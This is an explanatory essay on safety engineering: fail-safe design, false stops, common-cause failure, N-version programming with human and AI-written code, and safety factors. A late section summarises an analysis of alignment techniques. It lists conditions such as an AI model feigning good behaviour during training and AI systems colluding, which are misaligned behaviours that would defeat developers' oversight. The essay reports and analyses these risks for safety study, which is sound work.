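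A pilot thermocouple system is fail-safe but slow. BCcampus' *Describe Pilot Thermocouple Systems*, part of a Canadian textbook for gas fitters, says that the Gas Code allows up to 90 seconds for the fuel valve to lose power after the flame fails. For gas heavier than air, the limit is 20 seconds in appliances of up to 120 kilowatts. Another type of valve uses mains or 24-volt current to lift a disc, which falls under its own weight when the current stops. According to BCcampus' *Competency B1*, fitters must install this valve upright, because gravity doesn't close it properly when it is on its side.

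Ordinary practice deals well with the faults its designers anticipated, such as a pilot light going out or a power cut. Control Global's *Foolproof Fieldbus II* describes a fault they had not anticipated. The computer controlling an industrial heater stopped working, but its output cards still had power. The cards were set to hold their last value if communication ceased, so they kept the fuel valves where they were, and the heater overheated and needed extensive repairs. A passive valve that closes on loss of power would not have helped, because the power never failed.

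The three principles might change the design of a hypothetical household furnace as follows. For isolation, a spring keeps the gas valve shut. For incompatibility, the valve opens only while it receives a particular pattern of pulses, so a loose live wire cannot open it. If the computer sending the pulses froze, it would normally stop sending them, and the valve would close. For inoperability, a metal link with a low melting point melts if the house catches fire, letting a second spring shut off the gas permanently before the heat can damage the valve's seal.

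The comparison between a furnace and a weapon is weakest on incompatibility. Brewer argues that a weapon should not store information that ought to come only from a deliberate human act, because a fault might release it. A furnace has to switch itself on at night when nobody is there, so its controller must store the pulse pattern, and a software fault could send it at the wrong time.

Isolation also needs maintenance. After a furnace explosion in 2002, the British safety regulator, HSE, found that three of the five gas valves leaked and that the furnace had no flame-failure device (*Safe isolation and flame supervision of special atmosphere furnaces*).

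Incompatibility can be much simpler than a coded signal. Sandia National Laboratories' *Engineered Safety* (2015) describes a worker who connected a container of sulphuric acid to a pipe for sodium hydroxide, which reacts violently with the acid. The operator noticed at once and closed the valve, and about half a litre of acid spilled. Sandia then tried couplings shaped so that the acid and sodium hydroxide connectors cannot join, even if someone misreads a label.

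### What makes a state safe

All these examples assume that the system has a safe state it can enter. Leveson writes that moving to safety requires such a state and enough time to reach it between the detection of the hazard and the loss. The system must also be able to stay in that state without further action, and entering it must not harm anyone else.

Time can be the hardest of these on a railway. A train travelling at 200 kilometres per hour and braking at 0.8 metres per second squared needs about 1.9 kilometres to stop. A driver who first sees a red signal from 500 metres away cannot stop in time, so the railway has to give an earlier warning.

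The system must also be able to reach its safe state from every operating state. Leveson cites the early Apollo flights, which travelled to the Moon on a path that would carry the spacecraft back to Earth if its engine failed to put it into lunar orbit. Once the spacecraft was in orbit, the crew needed a working engine to return.

A reactor with its control rods inserted does not meet the third condition. The chain reaction has ended, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 6 per cent of full power immediately after shutdown and around half a per cent a day later. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power therefore still produces about 15 megawatts after a day. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out most of the power for cooling, and three cores melted. A reactor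 is in a safe state only if something carries away the remaining heat, preferably without pumps or electricity.

A stop that protects the system may still endanger others. A driverless car that stops in traffic can block an ambulance, and halting an AI agent during a task may leave other people with a half-finished change. Leveson mentions a French weather balloon whose emergency destruct system could do harm if triggered by mistake. She also distinguishes an emergency stop, which cuts all power, from a protective stop, which leaves some circuits live, because cutting the power can cause damage.

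### An airliner cannot stop

An airliner over the ocean has no safe state it can reach quickly. It crashes if its flight controls shut down, and the nearest runway may be hours away. The controls must therefore be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a failure. Plant Services, a trade magazine for factory engineers, similarly distinguishes fault-tolerant systems, which keep running after a fault, from fail-safe ones, which stop.

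The term "fail-safe" can be confusing in aviation. Leveson's list of "fail-safe design in aviation" includes redundancy, pilot warnings, practised crew procedures and structures that tolerate damage, most of which serve to keep the aircraft flying rather than give it a safe way to fail. Individual parts can still have a safe way to fail. If an engine loses several fan blades, the violent shaking could destroy the wing, so designers make the engine mount break before the wing does, and the engine falls away.

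The risk of losing both engines on a twin-engined airliner depends partly on the distance to a runway. Regulators limit how far such an aircraft may fly from a suitable airport, often to 180 minutes' flying on one engine. Suppose each engine fails once in 100,000 hours and a flight lasts ten hours. The chance that one of the two engines fails is about 1 in 5,000. If this happens at the farthest point, the other engine has to run for three more hours, and the chance that it fails in that time is 3 in 100,000. The product is 6 in a billion per flight, or 0.6 in a billion per flight hour, which is within the limit for a catastrophic condition. If the airport were ten hours away, the figure would be 2 in a billion per flight hour, which is over the nominal limit. The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, but contaminated fuel, for instance, could stop both.

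### The cost of false stops

A system that stops whenever something seems wrong will sometimes stop unnecessarily. *Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems*, a textbook chapter on industrial protection, warns that a plant designed to emphasize automatic shutdown will probably shut down more often than it needs to. It argues that protection must not make a plant uneconomic, because the plant would then have no reason to exist. Engineers who protect power grids call the ability to act when needed "dependability" and the ability to avoid acting when not needed "security", and improving one often worsens the other.

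An invented example with pressure sensors shows the trade-off. Suppose the sensors fail independently, and at any moment each has a 1 per cent chance of being stuck at a low reading, which would miss a real danger, and a 1 per cent chance of being stuck at a high reading, which would cause a false stop.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
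| Two sensors, either can stop the plant | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Letting either of two sensors stop the plant is the least likely arrangement to miss a danger but the most likely to cause false stops. Plant Services ranks it the same way. Using a majority vote among three sensors reduces both missed dangers and false stops compared with a single sensor, but the plant has to buy and maintain two more sensors.

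Operators see false stops far more often than real ones. If a dangerous pressure occurs once in ten years and a faulty sensor stops the plant once a month, they will see 120 false stops for every real one. Leveson notes that people grow insensitive to warnings that appear too often. An operator with a delivery due on Friday has good reason to believe that the next stop is false too. Bypassing the sensor saves time by preventing false stops, but it also means the sensor can't stop the plant when the pressure is dangerous.

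People also bypass safety devices on household heaters. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission told householders never to force a gas valve's reset control to stay down, because this disables the valve's protection. The warning does not show how common the practice was, and Leveson's advice about bypassing is an engineering rule of thumb that isn't based on a count of cases. But people in a cold house have an obvious incentive to do this when the pilot light keeps going out.

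Managers can forbid bypassing, but Sandia's *Engineered Safety* holds that controls which depend on people following instructions always fail eventually, and that having a second person check the first adds almost nothing. A better remedy is to find and fix the cause of the false stops, which is easier if the system reports which safeguard tripped, as Leveson recommends. She also describes interlocks that prevent anyone from disarming a protection system unless certain conditions hold, or from leaving it disabled after maintenance. These interlocks add complexity, and a crew may bypass one that blocks a legitimate repair the night before a deadline.

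## Redundancy and shared causes of failure

A majority vote among three pressure sensors works well only if the sensors fail independently. If one wrong setting or one bad batch of solder can disable all three, they protect the plant hardly better than a single sensor would. The value of redundancy therefore depends on how often the parts fail together, which is much harder to measure than how often each one fails.

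### One in a billion or one in 20,000

Suppose a chemical plant has three shutdown channels, each with its own sensor, wiring and valve, and any one of them can stop the plant. Each channel fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the channels fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion times (0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001).

Reliability engineers often allow for common-cause failure with the beta-factor model. It divides each channel's failures into a fraction β, whose causes disable every channel together, and an independent remainder. If p is the chance that one channel fails, the chance that all three fail is about

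βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With p at 0.001 and β at 5 per cent, the first term is 1 in 20,000 and the second is less than one in a billion. The probability that the plant loses all its protection is therefore about 50,000 times the figure from simple multiplication.

| Arrangement | Shared failures | Chance that every channel fails |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | – | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three channels | None | 1 in 1 billion |
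| Two channels | 5% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Three channels | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Four channels | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Three channels | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Three channels, each ten times more reliable | 5% | 1 in 200,000 |

The second channel makes the plant about 20 times safer, so redundancy is still worth having. The third and fourth add almost nothing, and the money would do more good spent on better channels or on removing shared causes of failure.

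The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, when a real one might disable two out of three. Shared failures are also so rare that engineers usually have to estimate β by judgement. But even a small β can greatly increase the estimated chance of failure. If the two Sandia subsystems that work in weapon accidents, each limited to one failure in 1,000, shared an illustrative 5 per cent of their failures, the chance of both failing would be about 1 in 20,000, fifty times the official limit.

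A shared cause can make several parts fail in the same way or in different ways. Brewer gives the example of a maintenance worker who follows a faulty procedure and leaves three identical valves open. He calls this a common-mode failure because the valves all fail in the same way. Lightning, however, might short-circuit one part, melt another and drive a third into an unsafe position, so an analyst who looked only for identical parts would miss this shared cause.

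### Voting, separation and diversity

When two channels disagree, the readings alone do not show which one is wrong, but detecting the disagreement is enough if the system has a safe state. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe a railway system around Gothenburg, Sweden, in which two different programs controlled the points and signals. If their results differed, the signals turned red. The Airbus A310 likewise used two programs to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on its wings. If the outputs stayed too far apart, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land using backup procedures.

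A system that must keep working needs at least three channels, so that two can outvote one. A two-out-of-three vote goes wrong when at least two channels fail. If channels fail independently, each with probability p, the probability of this is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in a million for channels that fail once in 1,000 demands. If 5 per cent of failures are shared, the vote goes wrong about once in 19,000 demands, compared with once in 20,000 when any single channel can stop the plant. Requiring two channels to agree therefore reduces protection very little in this case and prevents most false stops.

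Majority voting improves reliability only if each channel is right more than half the time. If three channels each fail independently 60 per cent of the time, the majority fails about 65 per cent of the time. A spare channel is also useless if the software ignores it. The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS flight-control software relied on only one at a time.

Physically separating redundant systems protects them against local damage. In 1989 the fan of the tail engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to move its flight controls, but all three had pipes in the tail near the engine, and the damage drained them. The crew steered with the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, where more than 100 of the 296 people on board died. One burst would have been less likely to cut all three systems if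 their pipes had followed widely separated routes.

Putting distance between copies does not help when they all contain the same design mistake. The remedy is diversity, which means using different designs, as with the two kinds of valve on the compressed-air tank. But a diverse channel has to be designed and tested separately, while an identical one only has to be ordered, so a project that is running late has a strong reason to buy the copy.

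### Two identical units on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement.

1. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One supplied the flight computer while the other ran alongside it as a backup.
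2. The software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. One of its calculations converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format with limited room.
3. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large to convert, and the software registered an error.
4. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. Both units did so almost simultaneously, and the flight computer had no valid orientation data left.

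Both units were in perfect working order when they switched themselves off. A third copy would have done the same.

The programmers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent, and reasoned that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin. Nobody seems to have checked this against the new rocket's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers had kept it so that the system would match Ariane 4's.

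The board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. If a circuit burns out in one unit, shutting that unit down makes sense because the other is probably fine. But if both units run the same faulty program, the same response shuts down both. Shutting down is also a fail-safe response, which requires a safe state that a rocket in flight doesn't have. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending its best available data. The board also wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best accepted methods show it is correct.

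Different software in the backup might have saved the rocket, if its programmers had happened to protect the conversion. But they would have worked from the same requirements, which omitted the trajectory.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs the versions in parallel and uses the majority result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one. Supporters hoped to offset some of this cost because each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. Knight and Leveson mention a suggestion to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Supporters also expected testing to be cheaper, since a tester could run two versions on many inputs and treat any agreement as correct.

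All of this depended on the versions failing independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in an experiment they published in 1986. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each worked from the same specification to write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran the programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million.

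Six of the programs never failed in a million tests, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of them. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed. Every program failed on fewer than 1 in 100 tests. Even if all 27 had failed independently on 1 in 100, the chance of eight failing on the same test at least once in a million tests would have been about 1 in 5,500.

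Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused some critics of misstating what the two had done. The experiment was limited, because most of the students had only a few months of work experience and they all solved one small problem. In the original conclusion, quoted by Ganssle, who writes about embedded computers, Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, but only for "the particular problem" in the experiment. They concluded that anyone who calculates the reliability of voting has to include failures that are not independent, but they did not conclude that voting is useless. Their paper also cites a survey that found common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe, so the problem was not confined to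 students.

### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on a difficult problem even when they work alone. They asked the students which parts had been hardest and got surprisingly similar answers.

A short calculation shows why this defeats independence. Let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. The chance that one program fails is the average of θ over all inputs. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is the average of θ², which equals

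(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result if failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more likely than they would be under independence.

Suppose no programmer makes a mistake on 998 of every 1,000 inputs, but half of all programmers mishandle each of the other two. A typical program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two independently written programs fail together once in 2,000 inputs, although multiplying their failure rates would predict once in a million. A two-out-of-three vote fails once in 1,000 inputs, the same rate as a single program. Voting would reduce failures if fewer than half of programmers mishandled the hard inputs, and increase them if more than half did.

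An ambiguous specification has a similar effect. If most programmers choose the wrong reading, it wins the vote, and separating the teams does not help because they all work from the same document. Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after an earlier experiment, and they sent further general corrections to all the student programmers. Their result therefore probably understates the effect of ambiguity in ordinary projects.

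Researchers can sometimes detect that programs fail together, but they cannot prove that very reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability levels life-critical systems need. Proving it would require the same impossibly long tests that redundancy was meant to avoid.

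### Forty-eight programs by AI agents

Large language models have made extra versions much less expensive to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents that write and test code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts. They then ran the 48 programs that passed the 200-test screening on a million tests.

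At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent did not eliminate these shared failures. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these shared failures came from the same geometry mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 6.

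The specification was also ambiguous about how to measure an angle. Two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers with the limited-precision comparison the specification requires. Some programs used one reading, while the reference program used the other.

Despite the shared mistakes, voting helped on average. A single program failed a mean of 387 times, compared with 131 for a group of three, averaged over all 17,296 possible groups. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

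The failures behind these averages were unevenly distributed. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, while one failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each without any voting. Of the groups of three, 68 per cent never failed. The remaining 5,452 groups failed on an average of 416 inputs, and none failed on more than 419. Voting eliminated failures caused by a single faulty program in a group but did very little when two members had the same fault.

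### Less than half the possible gain

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 competition problems in five languages, under three kinds of instruction. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, then simulated votes among three or five versions. They counted a program or group as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test.

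Voting among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. Groups of three achieved 0.43 of the gain that voting would have produced if the same programs had failed independently, and groups of five achieved 0.44. This fraction fell below 0.3 when all the versions came from one model. Using different models helped most, using different languages helped a little, and asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

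The failures overlapped even more on inputs at the limits of a problem, such as the largest allowed value. The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same error: they relied on overall totals and ignored how the values were arranged on a grid. A team that compared only the test results would have overestimated how much the programs' faults differed.

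Both studies reject the assumption that failures are independent, but they give different advice. Ron and colleagues recommend voting because a group of three programs does better than an average single program. Nogueira and colleagues advise teams to test the best single model first, because no combination in their study beat it. Their strongest pair scored 0.97, while the better model in that pair scored 0.98 on its own.

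The difference comes mainly from what each study compares the group with. Ron and colleagues' data also contain single programs that no group could beat, including all eleven accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex, an agent system. But the researchers could identify the perfect programs only because they had a reference program and a million tests. A team without those resources may pick a bad version, and voting is a sensible protection against that. If a team can identify the best version, it should use that version and expect only a modest benefit from adding others.

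Neither study demonstrates reliability close to what an airliner's flight controls need. If a program or group completes a million random tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails no more than about 3 times in a million. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available, so newer ones may do better. But the competition problems were clear and self-contained, which should have made shared misunderstandings less likely than in ordinary software.

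### Do better models make different mistakes?

Replacing weak models with strong ones may not prevent shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

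Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in their programs, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the answers matched, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests more often than their total failures would predict. Both findings could be true if strong models rarely fail together but usually give the same wrong answer when they do. The tasks and models also differed, so neither result settles the question for AI in general.

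In a voting system, wrong answers are more dangerous when they match. If two of three models give the same wrong answer, they outvote the third, and the system accepts the error with no sign of a problem. When all three answers differ, the system can detect the disagreement and stop or call a person.

The same problem affects a model that checks another model's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was stronger when both models came from the same company. This is a reason to consider a different kind of checker, such as a simple monitor that limits what an AI controller can do, before adding a second model.

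### Safety techniques that fail together

AI developers also combine methods for making a single system behave safely, in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how shared causes of failure affect this approach. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed under the same conditions.

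Dung and Mai then judge how seven alignment techniques, methods for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, would fare under seven adverse conditions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A variant uses another AI's ratings, and weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a less capable one. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and adjusts them directly. The table shows whether they think each condition could defeat these five techniques.

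| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback and weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept extra cost or lower performance | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI ability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model learns early to feign good behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No |
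| Narrow retraining causes widespread bad behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training carries over dangerously to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three feedback methods share almost all their weaknesses. According to Dung and Mai, this is because all three adjust an already trained model and rely on someone being able to judge its output. These methods also take the least work to adopt, so a developer in a hurry could easily use all three and have much less protection than three methods with different weaknesses would provide.

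Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In their discussion, Dung and Mai describe representation engineering as vulnerable only to early deception, but their table also marks it, like debate, as vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. If the table is right, combining the two would not protect against dangerous generalisation. The remaining two techniques have fewer weaknesses but would require far more resources. One of them, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. It is the only one of the seven techniques that the table lists as not vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

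All these verdicts are judgements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. A shared "yes" means that a condition could defeat both techniques, but nobody has measured how often it would. The table is useful as a list of possible common causes to investigate, like the one an engineer would draw up before choosing a value for β.

### Multiplying anyway

Some recent advice on AI still starts by multiplying failure rates. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to studies that call AI unsafe for laboratories because it misses too many hazards when tested alone. Radpour calculates that if a researcher misses 20 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant misses 30 per cent, the pair misses only 6 per cent. If the researcher is tired and misses half, the pair misses 15 per cent.

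The 6 per cent is correct only if the researcher spots the hazards that the AI misses as reliably as all the others. Those hazards may be harder for everyone, like the difficult inputs in the programming experiments. The argument behind these numbers is still a good one, in that some of an AI system's mistakes should differ from a person's because it does not get tired at the end of a night shift. Radpour also cites a medical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent.

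The researcher may also look less carefully when the AI gives no warning. Radpour acknowledges that over-reliance makes the two sets of errors overlap, and calls this the most dangerous situation, but the calculation leaves it out. Suppose the researcher acts on every correct warning. If they find only half of the hazards the AI misses, the pair misses 15 per cent of all hazards. If they find only a third, the pair misses 20 per cent, as many as the researcher would miss alone. Someone rushing to finish an experiment before a deadline has an extra reason to take the lack of a warning as permission to go ahead.

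A laboratory can avoid the assumption by setting up a hundred known hazards in harmless form and counting how many get past both the researcher and the AI. A hundred trials would usually be enough to tell a 6 per cent miss rate from a 20 per cent one.

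## Overdesign and safety margins

A spare made from the same bad steel as the original gives little protection, but engineers can allow for bad steel by making the original stronger than it needs to be. They usually express the extra strength as a factor of safety, the ratio of strength to expected load, which was 4 for the compressed-air tank. An inspector can check this factor in minutes, but it is a poor guide to the chance of failure unless engineers also know how much the strength and the load vary.

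### How often a factor of 2 fails

Suppose a port buys a large batch of steel hooks. The heaviest load a hook meets in its working life averages 100 kilonewtons, about the weight of a ten-tonne crate, with a standard deviation of 15 kilonewtons. About two thirds of the hooks will therefore meet a heaviest load between 85 and 115 kilonewtons. The hooks' strength also varies, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the average strength. A hook breaks when its load exceeds its strength, so failures occur where the two distributions overlap, as Larsen and Raju explain in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*.

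If load and strength vary independently and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, a single number gives the chance of failure. Engineers call it the reliability index:

(mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(strength SD² + load SD²)

SD stands for standard deviation. With a factor of 1.5, the average strength is 150 and its SD is 15. The top of the fraction is 50 and the bottom is √(15² + 15²), or about 21.2, so the index is 2.36. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 2.36 SDs below its mean about 0.9 per cent of the time, so about 9 hooks in 1,000 would break.

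| Factor of safety | Strength SD | Load SD | Reliability index | Chance that a hook breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 15 | 2.36 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 4.00 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 2.77 | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5.55 | About 1 in 70 million |

Raising the safety factor from 1.5 to 2 makes a failure almost 300 times less likely. But if the loads vary twice as much as the port assumed, the hooks with a factor of 2 break nearly 90 times as often, even though their design is the same. In the last row, a factor of 1.5 is far safer than a factor of 2 because the port knows its loads and its steel well. Uncertainty matters in the same way for the buffers that AI developers leave below a dangerous level of capability.

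The very small percentages are somewhat suspect because they depend on the far ends of the bell curve, where measurements are scarce. Suppose 1 hook in 1,000 has a hidden crack that halves its strength. With a factor of 2, the average cracked hook can hold only 100, so about half of them break. That adds 1 failure per 2,000 hooks, about sixteen times the 0.003 per cent in the table.

Engineers used safety factors long before they calculated probabilities of this kind. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineering professor at Stanford, told IEEE Spectrum that probabilistic risk analysis went against the traditions of engineering, which handled reliability with safety factors. *A history of the safety factors* (2011), an article in a journal for structural engineers, points out that it looks odd for a computer to work out the loads to a precision of 0.01 per cent and for the engineer then to add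 a margin of 50 to 100 per cent. The margin makes sense because a precise calculation can start from a poor estimate of the load. Larsen and Raju favour a compromise in which engineers study loads and strengths separately and set a factor for each.

### Why airliners manage with 1.5

American regulations require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times its limit load, unless they specify otherwise. The limit load is roughly the largest load that designers expect in service, so it is much higher than the load on an ordinary flight. The structure must also carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending.

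The 1.5 factor of safety used for aircraft came from experience rather than theory. According to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, the nominal factor was 2 in the early 1920s, and the US Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tails. Aircraft whose strength worked out at about 1.5 times their limit load were flying safely, so the factor stayed at 1.5. Zipay and colleagues reject some engineers' belief that the factor came from an aluminium alloy that breaks at about 1.5 times the stress at which it starts to bend permanently. The Air Corps chose the factor before it used that alloy, and the ratio for other aircraft materials of the time ranged from 1.25 to 1.85.

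Weight is the main reason not to use a higher safety factor. Zipay and colleagues use a formula from a study of aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight rises with the factor to the power 0.604. At a factor of 3.5, which is common for pressure vessels, the formula gives a structure about two thirds heavier. That factor is well outside the study's data, but the estimate shows why an aircraft designer would not adopt it.

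Saving weight is a weaker argument for lowering the safety factor. Zipay and colleagues also give a simple method for estimating the effect on safety, assuming that loads follow a bell curve and that the structure breaks at exactly the required strength. The last column shows the results of their method for a limit load three standard deviations above the mean.

| Factor | Structural weight saved | Chance that a load exceeds the strength |
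|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | – | 3 in a million |
| 1.4 | 4% | 13 in a million |
| 1.25 | 10.5% | 88 in a million |

The definition of the limit load matters even more than the factor. If designers set the limit load only two standard deviations above the mean and keep the factor of 1.5, the chance of failure rises to about 1,350 in a million. A manager who wants a lighter aircraft could therefore leave the factor alone and choose a more optimistic limit load. Zipay and colleagues warn that reliability depends on many other things, so the table shows how sensitive the risk is to these choices but does not forecast actual failure rates.

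Airlines can accept a low safety factor partly because they know their loads from decades of flight data. They also inspect an aircraft after a suspected overload and repair any damage before it flies again. Spacecraft use a slightly lower factor, 1.4, and NASA compensated by controlling the loads, for example by updating software on launch day to account for the wind.

Extra steel in a pressure vessel costs money but does not reduce the payload, because it stands on the ground. The owner may use the vessel for decades while its wall corrodes, and the foreword to ASME's 1943 boiler code mentions a margin for deterioration in service. The code's ordinary rules also require less analysis than aircraft rules do. The designer calculates the main stress in the wall and relies on the safety factor and some standard details to cover higher stresses around openings and joints.

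Comparing 3.5 with 1.5 overstates the difference, though, because the 3.5 applies to the stress at which the steel breaks. The code requires a factor of only 1.5 against the stress at which the steel begins to stretch permanently.

Hoisting ropes often have much higher safety factors. Their strands wear and break where an inspector may not see them, a jerk can multiply the load, and the rope may be lifting people. In the online forum thread *What is the Safest Rule of Thumb for Designing*, engineers suggested a factor of at least 2 for steady loads and as much as 12 for lifting people. These rules of thumb have no legal force.

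### From 5 to 3.5 in the boiler code

ASME's safety factor on breaking strength was 5 before the Second World War. The committees cut it to 4 during the war to save steel, according to a history reprinted in Oland, Lower and Rose's *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Evaluation and Equivalence Study* (2017). The shortage was a reason to use less steel, but it didn't show that thinner boilers were safe. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) dates the factor of 4 to the 1950s, perhaps because the wartime change was temporary at first.

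The next advance came from better analysis. Jones (1989) recalls that pressure vessel designers began to find the finite element method useful in the early 1960s. The method divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the stress in each. A committee was already looking for ways to allow higher stresses without reducing safety. ASME (1969) described the committee's approach as substituting detailed knowledge of the stresses for "a larger factor which really reflected lack of knowledge". In 1968 ASME published alternative rules, Division 2, with a factor of 3. Designers who used this lower factor had to meet stricter requirements, including a detailed stress analysis where the standard shapes did not apply.

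Makers who used the ordinary rules still had to meet the factor of 4. Most other countries did not apply such a factor to breaking strength, so foreign competitors could use thinner walls. In 1996 the code committees asked a research group with close ties to them whether lowering the factor would be safe. The group reviewed burst tests, failure records, steel toughness, welding and inspection, and recommended 3.5, which ASME adopted in 1999.

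Trade gave the committees a motive to lower the factor, but real evidence also supported the change. A good service record at a factor of 4 cannot show how much lower the factor could safely go, because the vessels never used the strength that would be given up. Burst tests help because engineers raise the pressure until the vessel breaks. Better steel and inspection also reduce the scatter in strength, which in the hook example allowed a lower factor with less risk. The committees lowered the factor by a small step and, as The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) notes, kept the factor of 1.5 against permanent stretching.

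That second factor limited how much steel a maker could save. For a hypothetical steel that begins to stretch permanently at 210 megapascals and breaks at 520, the old rule allowed a stress of 130, a quarter of the breaking strength. Dividing the breaking strength by 3.5 would allow 149, but the limit on stretching is two thirds of 210, or 140. The allowed stress therefore rises by 8 per cent instead of the 14 per cent that the new factor alone would permit.

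Some states were slow to accept the new values, and Indiana refused to apply them to old vessels. If a vessel's wall thickness depends only on the safety factor, lowering the factor from 4 to 3.5 cuts the required thickness by an eighth. An owner could have found that a boiler had lost a tenth of its wall to corrosion, repeated the calculation with the new factor and declared it sound. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board's *Permitted Stress Values for Boiler and Pressure Vessel Calculations* limits owners to the stress that the code allowed when the vessel was built. This was sensible, because a boiler from 1960 lacks modern steel and welds.

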